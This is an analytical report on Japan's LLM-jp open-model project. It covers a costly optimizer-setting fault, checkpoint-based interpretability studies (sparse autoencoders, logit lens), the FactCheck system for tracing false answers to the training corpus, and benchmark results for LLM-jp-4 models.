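Oda (2025), in *LLM-jp-3 and beyond*, explained that $\varepsilon$ should be $10^{-8}$ but that Meta's technical report on Llama 2 gives $10^{-5}$. LLMC's models learned very slowly with the larger value. In LLMC's comparison runs, training was about three times faster with $10^{-8}$.

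The engineers found the fault by testing the model during training. Miyao described the routine in answers NII (2024) published after a symposium that September. His group runs a standard set of Japanese tests on saved checkpoints, which takes little computation because they don't have to train a new model for each measurement. The 172-billion-parameter model scored poorly, and an investigation traced the problem to the optimizer setting. The model-building group presented the fault at LLM-jp's meeting on 30 July 2024.

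The later of two versions saved from the failed run had been trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, two-thirds of the planned 2.1 trillion, according to NII's *Release of LLM-jp-3 172B alpha1 and alpha2*. Oda spoke of a huge loss of computing but gave no price. As a rough comparison, Suzuki estimated that training BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, on 366 billion tokens would cost about $5 million at Google's cloud prices. The failed run covered nearly four times as many tokens, so even with more efficient processors it would probably have cost several million dollars at such prices.

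Restarting also took time. LLMC restarted its 1.8- and 13-billion-parameter models as well. *Collaborative Development of Foundation Models at Japanese Academia* (Oda, 2025) shows a 70-billion-parameter model on the original timeline, but not among the retries or in the finished series. A summary by the funding agency NEDO, *オープンかつ日本語に強いGPT-3級大規模言語モデルの構築・事業成果概要*, records about 400 billion tokens of training within the grant period, against 1.35 trillion planned. The 400 billion probably covers only the second attempt, which finished on 13 December 2024.

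Meta's own models had worked, so either Meta used a different value from the one it reported or something else in its set-up compensated. Outsiders cannot tell which, because Meta released Llama 2's weights without its training code, and this is a good practical argument for publishing code. LLMC also told other Japanese developers about the fault and learned that some had run into it too. A written warning was enough to help them, without the corpus or the checkpoints.

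LLMC published the failed versions anyway, with a note that they performed much worse than its earlier models. They may still be useful for comparison, because one was trained on 0.7 trillion tokens and another on 1.4 trillion. NII's *Release of LLM-jp-3 172B beta2* describes a version from the successful run that was also trained on about 1.4 trillion. A researcher could therefore compare two networks of the same size after about the same amount of training, one with the bad setting and one without. The comparison would be imperfect if LLMC changed anything else when it restarted.

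### When test scores rise

Nishida and colleagues tested checkpoints of all eight models on nine kinds of Japanese task, showing the model four worked examples before each question. When the models were large enough to make progress on a task, their scores followed one of three courses:

| Course of the score | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Rises gradually throughout | Finding names and the attitudes expressed towards them, grammatical analysis, translation, open questions, reading comprehension |
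| Jumps early, stalls, then rises again late | Examination questions, other multiple-choice questions, judging whether one sentence follows from another |
| Stays near zero, then rises late | Arithmetic |

The early jump in score came from the model learning to answer in the right form, rather than learning to choose the right answer. The researchers measured how often the model's reply was one of the permitted options, whether right or wrong. This share rose sharply to 100% somewhere between 1 billion and 10 billion tokens of training, at the same time as the score jumped. The score then stalled near the level a program would reach by always repeating the most common answer among the four examples. Only the larger models later began to choose correctly more often.

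Models with 980 million parameters or fewer solved almost no arithmetic problems, while those with 1.8 billion or more began to improve markedly after training on about 100 billion tokens. Some of these changes probably look more sudden than they are because the multiple-choice and arithmetic tests give no credit for nearly correct answers.

More training and more parameters did not always raise scores. The 172-billion-parameter model's average score levelled off at about 1 trillion tokens, less than halfway through training. Its scores on open questions and sentence inference fell towards the end, and the 13-billion-parameter model scored higher than it did on finding names.

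None of this would be visible in a finished model. It is useful to evaluators because it shows that a model with almost no knowledge of a subject can get a middling score on a multiple-choice test. For a single model, though, a simple baseline would show the same thing without any checkpoints.

### Sparse autoencoders

Test scores show when a model's answers improve but reveal little about what changes inside it. Each layer of the model passes a list of numbers for each token to the next layer. A single number seldom has a clear meaning, because the model can represent more concepts than the list has numbers by giving each concept a pattern that overlaps with others. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much smaller network trained to separate these patterns by rewriting the list as a combination of a few features from a large set.

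Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025), in *How LLMs Learn*, used a type called TopK. If $x$ is the list of numbers, the autoencoder calculates:

$$z=\text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{pre}}$$

The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ gives every feature a score. TopK keeps the $K$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's pattern, and the autoencoder adds up the patterns of the remaining features, weighted by their scores, to get $\hat x$, an approximation of $x$. Training adjusts $W_{\text{enc}}$, $W_{\text{dec}}$ and the offset $b_{\text{pre}}$ to reduce the squared error $L=\|x-\hat x\|_2^2$.

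Suppose the list has only two numbers, $x=(0.8,\,0.6)$, and the autoencoder has three features with the patterns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Let the offset be zero, let $K$ be 1, and let the encoder use the same patterns as the decoder. Then:

1. The three scores are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96.
2. TopK keeps only the third, so $z=(0,\,0,\,0.96)$.
3. The approximation is 0.96 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.576, 0.768).
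4. The squared error is 0.224² + 0.168² ≈ 0.078.

The autoencoder represents two numbers with one feature, which introduces a small error. To find out what the feature means, a researcher collects the texts in which it is most active and looks for what they have in common.

Inaba and colleagues took their lists, each of 2,048 numbers, from the 12th of the 24 layers in LLM-jp's 1.8-billion-parameter model. Their autoencoders had 32,768 features, of which 32 could be active at once. An autoencoder with too few features may merge separate concepts, and one with too many may split a concept into several. They used 165 million tokens of Wikipedia, half Japanese and half English, taking only the first 64 tokens of each article. They trained a separate autoencoder for each of six checkpoints, at steps 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 988,240, and each autoencoder took about an hour to train on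 two processors.

They then collected up to 50 texts that most strongly activated each feature and sorted the features in two ways. By language, a feature counted as English or Japanese if at least 90% of its text was in that language, and otherwise as mixed. A program did this for all 32,768 features. By meaning, the researchers themselves sorted the first 100 features at each checkpoint into four classes:

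- Token-level features respond to one token, such as "cat".
- Synonymy features respond to different expressions of one meaning, such as "cat" and its Japanese equivalent, ねこ.
- Similarity features respond to related meanings, such as "cat" and "dog".
- Uninterpretable features have no pattern that the researchers could see.

At step 100, features responded to apparently random fragments. One was active on "Earl", "pollution" and the Japanese for "Japan's". By step 10,000, some features responded to a single word in one language, such as "known" in English or 設備 (equipment) in Japanese. In the finished model, one feature responded to definitions of terms in either language, and another to descriptions of a substance's colour, smell or state.

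The proportions changed in the same way. Most features were mixed at first, then the share of English and Japanese features grew, and late in training mixed features became more common again. Token-level features increased until the middle of training, and concept-level features increased after that. Inaba and colleagues concluded that the model first learns each language separately and then connects them, and that it moves from single tokens to concepts.

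The language count alone would not support this conclusion. A feature that responds at random to a collection half in Japanese and half in English will nearly always count as mixed, and so will one that responds to the same idea in both languages. Telling them apart requires reading the examples, so the argument depends on the features that people sorted by hand. With 100 features per checkpoint, the margin of error on a proportion can be about 10 percentage points. The researchers acknowledged that this sorting was subjective. They also listed as limitations the autoencoder's imperfect approximation, features with several meanings, and their reliance on one model and dataset.

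About 90% of the training took place between the last two checkpoints, so the first version of the study could not show when in that period the languages became connected. It also could not follow an individual feature from one checkpoint to the next, because feature 9 in one autoencoder has no particular relation to feature 9 in the next. The early checkpoints are still a useful control. If autoencoders produced meaningful-looking features from any network, they should have produced many at step 10, and they did not.

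The final version, *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual*, appeared at EMNLP in 2025, and Kurohashi summarised it for MEXT in July 2026. The team studied five models, from 150 million to 3.7 billion parameters, at 16 checkpoints and in every layer, 1,572 combinations in all. They again found that the models learned the languages separately before linking them. Bilingual features were most common in the middle layers, and larger models had more of them and more context-dependent features. The first result is therefore less likely to be an accident of one layer or one model size, although all five models belong to one family and share a corpus and two main languages.

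The study depended more on the checkpoints than on the training corpus. Its Wikipedia text came from LLM-jp's corpus, but another copy of Wikipedia would probably have worked as well. The published corpus would matter for the next step, finding out whether particular texts, such as translations, cause the model to connect the languages.

### The logit lens

The working group's other main study of bilingual models needed only finished weights. In a language model's last layer, a matrix $W_U$ turns the list of numbers $h$ into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies this last step to an earlier layer $\ell$:

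$$p_\ell=\text{softmax}(W_U h_\ell)$$

Earlier researchers had used this method on Llama 2, which Meta trained mostly on English. When it translated between two other languages, its middle layers favoured the English word for the answer and later layers switched to the right language.

Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *What Language Do Non-English-Centric Language Models Think in?*, asked whether this holds for models with more Japanese training. *What Language Do Japanese-specialized Large Language Models Think in?*, an article in a machine translation journal, makes a similar comparison of three models: Llama 2, Swallow (which Japanese researchers made by training Llama 2 further on Japanese), and an LLM-jp model trained from the start on a balance of English and Japanese. The test used 166 words with equivalents in English, French, Japanese and Chinese, chosen so that their spellings differed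 across the languages.

When the models filled a gap with a Japanese word, Llama 2's middle layers gave higher probability to English words. Swallow's middle layers also gave noticeable probability to Japanese words, and English words were almost absent from LLM-jp's middle layers. When the models translated from English into other languages, the share of Japanese in the middle layers was higher for target languages more similar to Japanese.

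The article also gives an example of how this could affect an answer. When Llama 2 was asked in Japanese which month the Japanese school year begins, its middle layers favoured September, as would be correct for America, and the correct answer, April, appeared only in later layers. September appeared in only one layer of Swallow, layer 36, and did not appear in LLM-jp. The article therefore suggests correcting a model's knowledge in its main language, which is plausible, but the example covers only one question.

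Llama 2 and Swallow make the best comparison, because Swallow was built from Llama 2 and differs mainly in its added Japanese training. LLM-jp also differs from both in its vocabulary and the rest of its data, so the language balance may not explain everything. "Think" is also a loose word here, because the lens only finds the vocabulary items closest to a layer's activity. It may give misleading results for early layers, whose activity may not yet be in the form that the last layer uses.

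Inaba and colleagues found many bilingual features in the middle layers, where LLM-jp seems to use mostly Japanese for a Japanese task. Both findings can be true because the two methods measure different things. A feature for "defining a term" can be active in both languages even if the closest vocabulary item at that moment is Japanese.

It is also unclear how much the language of the middle layers matters. Oseki described a 2025 study in which Ozaki and colleagues added distracting text to prompts, such as repeated instructions to think in English, to test whether changing the model's internal language would affect its output. Their findings indicated that it did not.

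### Later work and the effect on reliability

Research on these subjects continued in 2026. Matsuda and Asahara studied how grammatical ability develops during training, in a paper listed by NINJAL, Japan's national institute for language research. LLMC researchers argued, in a paper listed on NII's research poster, that language models learn universal representations of numbers.

It is harder to say how much outsiders use the checkpoints. Kurohashi reported that people had downloaded LLM-jp's models and datasets more than 4.74 million times by July 2026, but that total counts downloads for a study of 16 checkpoints the same way as downloads for trying out a chatbot. The studies by Nishida, Inaba and their colleagues both had authors at NII. Suzuki hoped that researchers everywhere would adopt LLMC's model as a standard one to study, but this evidence is too weak to show that they have.

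The clearest practical gain came from the simplest method, running ordinary tests on a half-trained model. LLMC found a costly fault this way and went on to build a model with better general performance. Nobody has shown that the work on features or internal languages has made a model give fewer false answers. Kurohashi's plan for fiscal 2025 treated hallucinations as a separate problem, to be analysed with the corpus search and a classifier.

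## Checking false answers against the training corpus, 2026

In April 2025 Kurohashi gave MEXT's information committee a two-stage plan for studying hallucination. LLMC's researchers would first use the corpus search and a classifier to look for patterns in false answers from the models they had built the year before, then work out how such answers arise. He scheduled both stages for the fiscal year ending in March 2026.

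In March 2026 Kiyomaru and colleagues presented LLM-jp FactCheck, a system that compares a model's answers with its training corpus. The simplest explanation for a false answer is that the corpus contained it. Web pages contain many errors, and if most hallucinations repeated them, developers could fix much of the problem by cleaning the corpus.

### From an answer to a label

A user chats with a model and presses a button to check one of its answers. The system then works in four steps:

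1. It splits the answer into claims, each stating a single fact, and replaces pronouns with names so that every claim makes sense alone.
2. It drops anything that nobody could check against a source, such as greetings, questions, commands and opinions.
3. It uses each remaining claim as a search query and retrieves the three chunks of the corpus that match it best by word overlap. A chunk has at most 300 tokens.
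4. It compares the claim with these chunks and labels it supported, contradicted or undecided.

GPT-4o, a closed model from OpenAI, does steps 1, 2 and 4 by following written instructions.

Kiyomaru and colleagues illustrate this with an answer that thanks the user for the question and calls Donald Trump a Democratic president of the United States. The system drops the thanks and checks the remaining claims separately. It finds a passage describing Trump as president and labels that claim supported. Another passage mentions that he ran as a Republican, so it labels the claim about his party contradicted. Checking the whole answer at once would show that it contained an error, but not which claim was wrong. Splitting the answer also improves the search, because a query about several facts tends to retrieve less relevant passages.

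"Supported" means that the retrieved text agrees with the claim, not that the claim is true. If a model wrote that the earth is flat and the search found a page that agreed, the system would label the claim supported. Ordinary fact-checking systems avoid this by searching reliable, current sources, and a training corpus is neither. The labels are therefore most useful to a researcher who already knows the right answer and wants to know how the model came to give its own:

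| Model's answer | Corpus supports it | No support found |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The model may have learned the fact directly | It may have pieced the fact together from other text |
| Wrong | It may have learned a falsehood | The error probably has another cause |

### Twenty quiz answers

Kiyomaru and colleagues tried the system on the tuned version of LLM-jp-3 172B. They took questions from AI王 ("AI King"), a Japanese quiz competition for computers, and selected 10 that the model had answered correctly and 10 that it had answered wrongly.

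The corpus supported all 10 correct answers. For example, when the model named Isaac Newton as the scientist who supposedly discovered gravity by watching an apple fall, the search found a passage with the same story. The researchers concluded that the model had probably learned these facts from direct statements rather than by piecing them together.

They found no support for any of the 10 wrong answers, and for 8 of them the corpus contained the correct fact. One question was when "prime time" on Japanese television, which starts at 19:00, ends. The model's answer was that it usually runs from about 19:00 to 22:00. The search retrieved a passage that correctly gives the hours as 19:00 to 23:00, so the system labelled the claim contradicted.

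The correct fact was available in those eight cases, so missing data cannot explain the errors. Kiyomaru and colleagues suggest that either the fact never became established in the model, or the model had learned it but failed to recall it when answering. FactCheck can't distinguish between these explanations. A researcher could try asking the prime-time question in several ways, or measuring the probability the model assigns to "23:00". Either test needs only the model's weights. If the right answer sometimes ranked first, that would point to a failure to recall the fact. If it never did, the checkpoints could show whether an earlier version of the model had learned it.

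The model may also have confused prime time with "golden time", which is what Japanese broadcasters call the hours from 19:00 to 22:00. An LLMC paper on splitting claims quotes an answer to the same question, apparently from a smaller model, that gives the right hours for prime time but adds that people generally call this slot golden time. FactCheck would miss a page with the correct hours for golden time as a possible source of the confusion, because the page would not support the wrong answer about prime time.

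### How far the test goes

Finding no support in 10 cases does not show that models never repeat falsehoods from their training text. Suppose the corpus supports a share $p$ of all the model's wrong answers. The chance of finding no support in 10 randomly chosen cases is $(1-p)^{10}$, which falls to 5% when

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/10}\approx 0.26$$

The true share could therefore be as high as about 26%, at a one-sided 95% bound. By the same method, the share of wrong answers for which the corpus contains the correct fact could be as low as about 49%. Both figures assume that the researchers chose the cases at random, which they do not state.

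The first figure also depends on the search finding any support that exists, which Kiyomaru and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote they cannot guarantee. The search uses the false claim as the query, so a page with the same mistake in similar words should rank high. But it could easily miss a page that worded the mistake differently, and accurate pages about prime time could fill all three places. The researchers also searched only the corpus used for initial training, although the model had learned from tuning data too.

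The corpus contained the right fact for all 10 questions the model answered correctly and for at least 8 of the 10 it got wrong. With so few questions, a difference this large in either direction would arise by chance nearly half the time. Knowing that a fact is in the corpus is therefore little help in predicting whether the model will get it right.

How often a fact appears in the training corpus may matter more. Kiyomaru and colleagues mention frequency and wording as possible factors, and the earlier memorization study found that models reproduced repeated passages far more often than rare ones. FactCheck retrieves only three chunks per claim, so it cannot count how often a fact appears. Counting this for a few hundred questions, including both correctly and incorrectly answered ones, would be a much better test.

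Using GPT-4o as the judge also weakens a method meant to make models more transparent. Kiyomaru and colleagues do not report how accurately GPT-4o splits or labels claims, and it may rely on information from its own training instead of the retrieved text. One of its instructions is to answer "false" only when the text contradicts a claim, but the example that follows explains a "false" label by saying that the text does not support the claim. GPT-4o could therefore label a claim false when the text does not address it. People can check 20 cases by reading the passages, but a study of thousands would depend on the judge.

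### A leaked question, and another way to search

The search also found one of the quiz questions in the training corpus. The question asked for the rival of the Sharks in *West Side Story*, and the model correctly answered the Jets. Both question and answer appeared as a data record in a web article by someone who had entered the AI王 competition, so the model may have learned the answer from the quiz data instead of from text about the film. The record was number 1 in its set, which made it an obvious sample to print, so most of the other questions may not have leaked in this way.

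The need to check for leaked test questions is a better argument for publishing a corpus than the result on wrong answers. Anyone can look up the hours of prime time in a reliable source, but they need the training text to find out whether it contained a test question. Developers often compare models by their test scores, and a leak can make a model look more knowledgeable than it is.

OLMoTrace, which Liu and colleagues published in 2025 for the fully open OLMo models, instead looks for exact matches between pieces of the model's answer and pieces of training text. As Kiyomaru and colleagues describe it, the program does not check whether the text supports the answer. For the prime-time answer, it might find "19:00 to 22:00" on a page about golden time or a shop's opening hours, and the reader would have to notice that those hours were not for prime time. It would find the passage with the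 correct hours only if that passage shared other wording with the answer. FactCheck is therefore better suited to finding passages that contradict the model's answer, although OLMoTrace is better for finding copied text and has no judge that could mislabel a passage.

Kiyomaru and colleagues plan to add dense search, using a multilingual network to compare texts by meaning. This would make paraphrased errors harder to overlook. It might also find English support for correct answers that seem to have none in Japanese.

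### Better claims and harder questions

FactCheck can go wrong at its first step, when it splits an answer into claims. In *LLM の生成テキストの真偽検証のための日本語言説分解データセットの構築*, Masano, Keyaki, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2025) translated a prompt that worked well for splitting English text, but in Japanese the claims were often too small or too large. They therefore began to build a dataset of answers split by hand and wrote guidelines for splitting them.

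The source material is 1,000 quiz answers from LLM-jp's 13-billion-parameter model. One question asks which fish in the cod family has a name written with the characters for "fish under the ice". The answer is komai, or saffron cod, but the model answered Alaska pollock. It correctly added that pollock roe becomes tarako, but wrongly said that the milt becomes mentaiko, which also comes from roe. A single label for the whole answer would hide its correct parts.

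The guidelines require each claim to make sense on its own, and the claims together to preserve nearly all the original information. People usually split lists into separate claims, but not always. If an answer says that Wagner's four *Ring* operas form one great story, splitting the list would produce four false claims, each saying that one opera forms the whole story. The words "in Japanese television" must also stay in every claim about prime time because the hours differ between countries. Without them, the search might retrieve an American page and FactCheck might label a correct claim as contradicted.

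In a trial, two of the researchers split an answer about Hercule Poirot into exactly the same claims. They disagreed about how to split an answer naming Japan's five regent houses. One made a separate claim for each house, while the other kept the list together as a definition. The paper is an interim report and gives no overall measure of agreement.

LLMC has also built new factual tests. *大規模言語モデル等の透明性・信頼性の確保に向けた研究開発* (2026), a summary of the center's work on the national supercomputer ABCI, describes BuzzerQA, a set of Japanese questions modelled on quizzes for people. The summary describes it as hard enough for the latest models. Kurohashi's 2025 report lists JSocialFact, a published set of tuning data about false and misleading information in Japanese. Neither document gives a size or scores for the dataset it covers.

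There are scores for a smaller test of Japanese culture. It began as 200 open questions, which LLMC rewrote as multiple choice in May 2026. Kurohashi reported these results that July:

| Model | Share correct |
|---|---:|
| LLM-jp-4 32B-A3B | 55.2% |
| LLM-jp-4 8B | 46.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B (Alibaba) | 21.3% |
| LLM-jp-3.1 8x13B | 0.5% |

The published example question, about manners at a hot spring, has four options. If the other questions do too, a model could score about 25% by guessing. LLM-jp's older model scored far below that, so it probably failed to answer in the required form. The table therefore can't show how much more the newer models know than the older one, but their lead over the two foreign models is more informative.

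### What LLMC had delivered by late 2026

FactCheck carried out part of the 2025 plan by comparing false answers with the training corpus, but it did not establish how those answers arise. Kurohashi's report for the year describes no study of hallucination, which it mentions only as a risk of using AI to review grant applications.

LLMC made more progress on building models. In April 2026 it released two LLM-jp-4 models, one with 8.6 billion parameters and the other, 32B-A3B, with 32 billion. The larger one is a mixture of experts, a network that uses only some of its parameters for each token, in this case about 3.8 billion. A 33-billion-parameter model that uses all its parameters had followed by 24 August. On that date, Murata (2026) noted in *なぜいま30Bクラスのオープンモデルが“熱い”のか* that Meta, NVIDIA and Alibaba had recently released open models of about the same size.

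LLM-jp's model card for the 33-billion-parameter model gives the scores below. GPT-5.4 did the grading, out of 10 for MT-Bench, a test of conversation, and out of 5 for the other two:

| Model | MT-Bench, Japanese | MT-Bench, English | AnswerCarefully (safety) | Questions written by people |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LLM-jp-4 8B | 7.54 | 7.79 | 3.69 | 3.54 |
| LLM-jp-4 32B-A3B | 7.82 | 7.86 | 3.70 | 3.61 |
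| LLM-jp-4 33B | 8.00 | 8.24 | 3.79 | 3.79 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 7.33 | 7.85 | 3.55 | 3.16 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 7.29 | 7.69 | 4.00 | 4.07 |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 8.87 | 8.89 | 4.43 | 4.82 |

NII reported in *Release of New Japanese LLMs* (2026) that both April models had beaten GPT-4o on MT-Bench. However, all three LLM-jp-4 models score below GPT-4o on the other two measures, safety and questions written by people. They compare well with gpt-oss-20b, which is closer to them in size. None of these tests measures how often a model states something false.

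The new corpus is much larger than the old one, but most of the growth is in English. Kurohashi's July report gives the amount of Japanese text prepared, a measure MEXT uses to judge the project, as 19.5 trillion tokens. According to NII's release, that is the total for all languages. About 17.8 trillion tokens are English and only 700 billion are Japanese, so the report's figure is nearly 28 times too high. The large share of English also makes multilingual search more important if FactCheck is used on these models in future.

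Most of the LLM-jp-4 corpus is public. LLM-jp's *Release* page links to the main corpus, two further collections used late in training, and the tuning data. It also links to checkpoints for the 8B and 32B-A3B models but not for the 33B model. According to the model card, licensing terms prevent the release of some of the training text. If outsiders search the public part and find no support for a false answer, that support may still be in the unreleased part.

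In September 2026 LLMC's *大規模言語モデル「LLM-jp-4.1」シリーズを公開* (2026) announced new versions of all three models. Better tuning improved their mathematics and science and enabled them to use outside programs. LLMC also trained them to answer more briefly, because earlier versions tended to include things users hadn't asked for. Shorter answers might contain fewer false statements, as the pollock answer suggests, but LLMC reports no test of that. The center was already working on LLM-jp-4.2.

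An outside company, Third-intelligence, has built on the series by training the 32B-A3B model further in reasoning, mathematics and programming, as it describes in *llm-jp-4-kappa-32b-a3b-v0.1*.

LLMC planned to build a model with at least 670 billion parameters in fiscal 2025. In April 2026 NII instead announced a mixture-of-experts model with 332 billion parameters, and by July Kurohashi listed it at 305 billion, less than half the original minimum. His slides don't include a reason for the reduction. Training began in July on 256 processors and should finish by March 2027. LLM-jp's Japanese release list, updated for LLM-jp-4.1, does not yet include the model.

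The goals have changed as well. The five-year plan of April 2025 included work on outside knowledge and preventing hallucination. In July 2026 Kurohashi set out six goals for March 2029. None of them mentions hallucination, though one is reliable AI for schools, hospitals and public offices. LLMC's programme for a symposium on 5 November lists a talk by Oseki on moving from explaining language models to controlling them.

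Accuracy will matter more in these settings than in a quiz. Kurohashi reported that a medical model built on LLM-jp had reached the pass mark for Japan's medical licensing examination and that its developers had enabled it to consult clinical guidelines before answering. Masano and colleagues cite studies in which outside documents reduced hallucinations, but also one on legal questions in which errors remained. Consulting documents might also have corrected many of the quiz answers, since the corpus contained the right fact in 8 of the 10 cases, though a good encyclopedia would probably have worked just as well.
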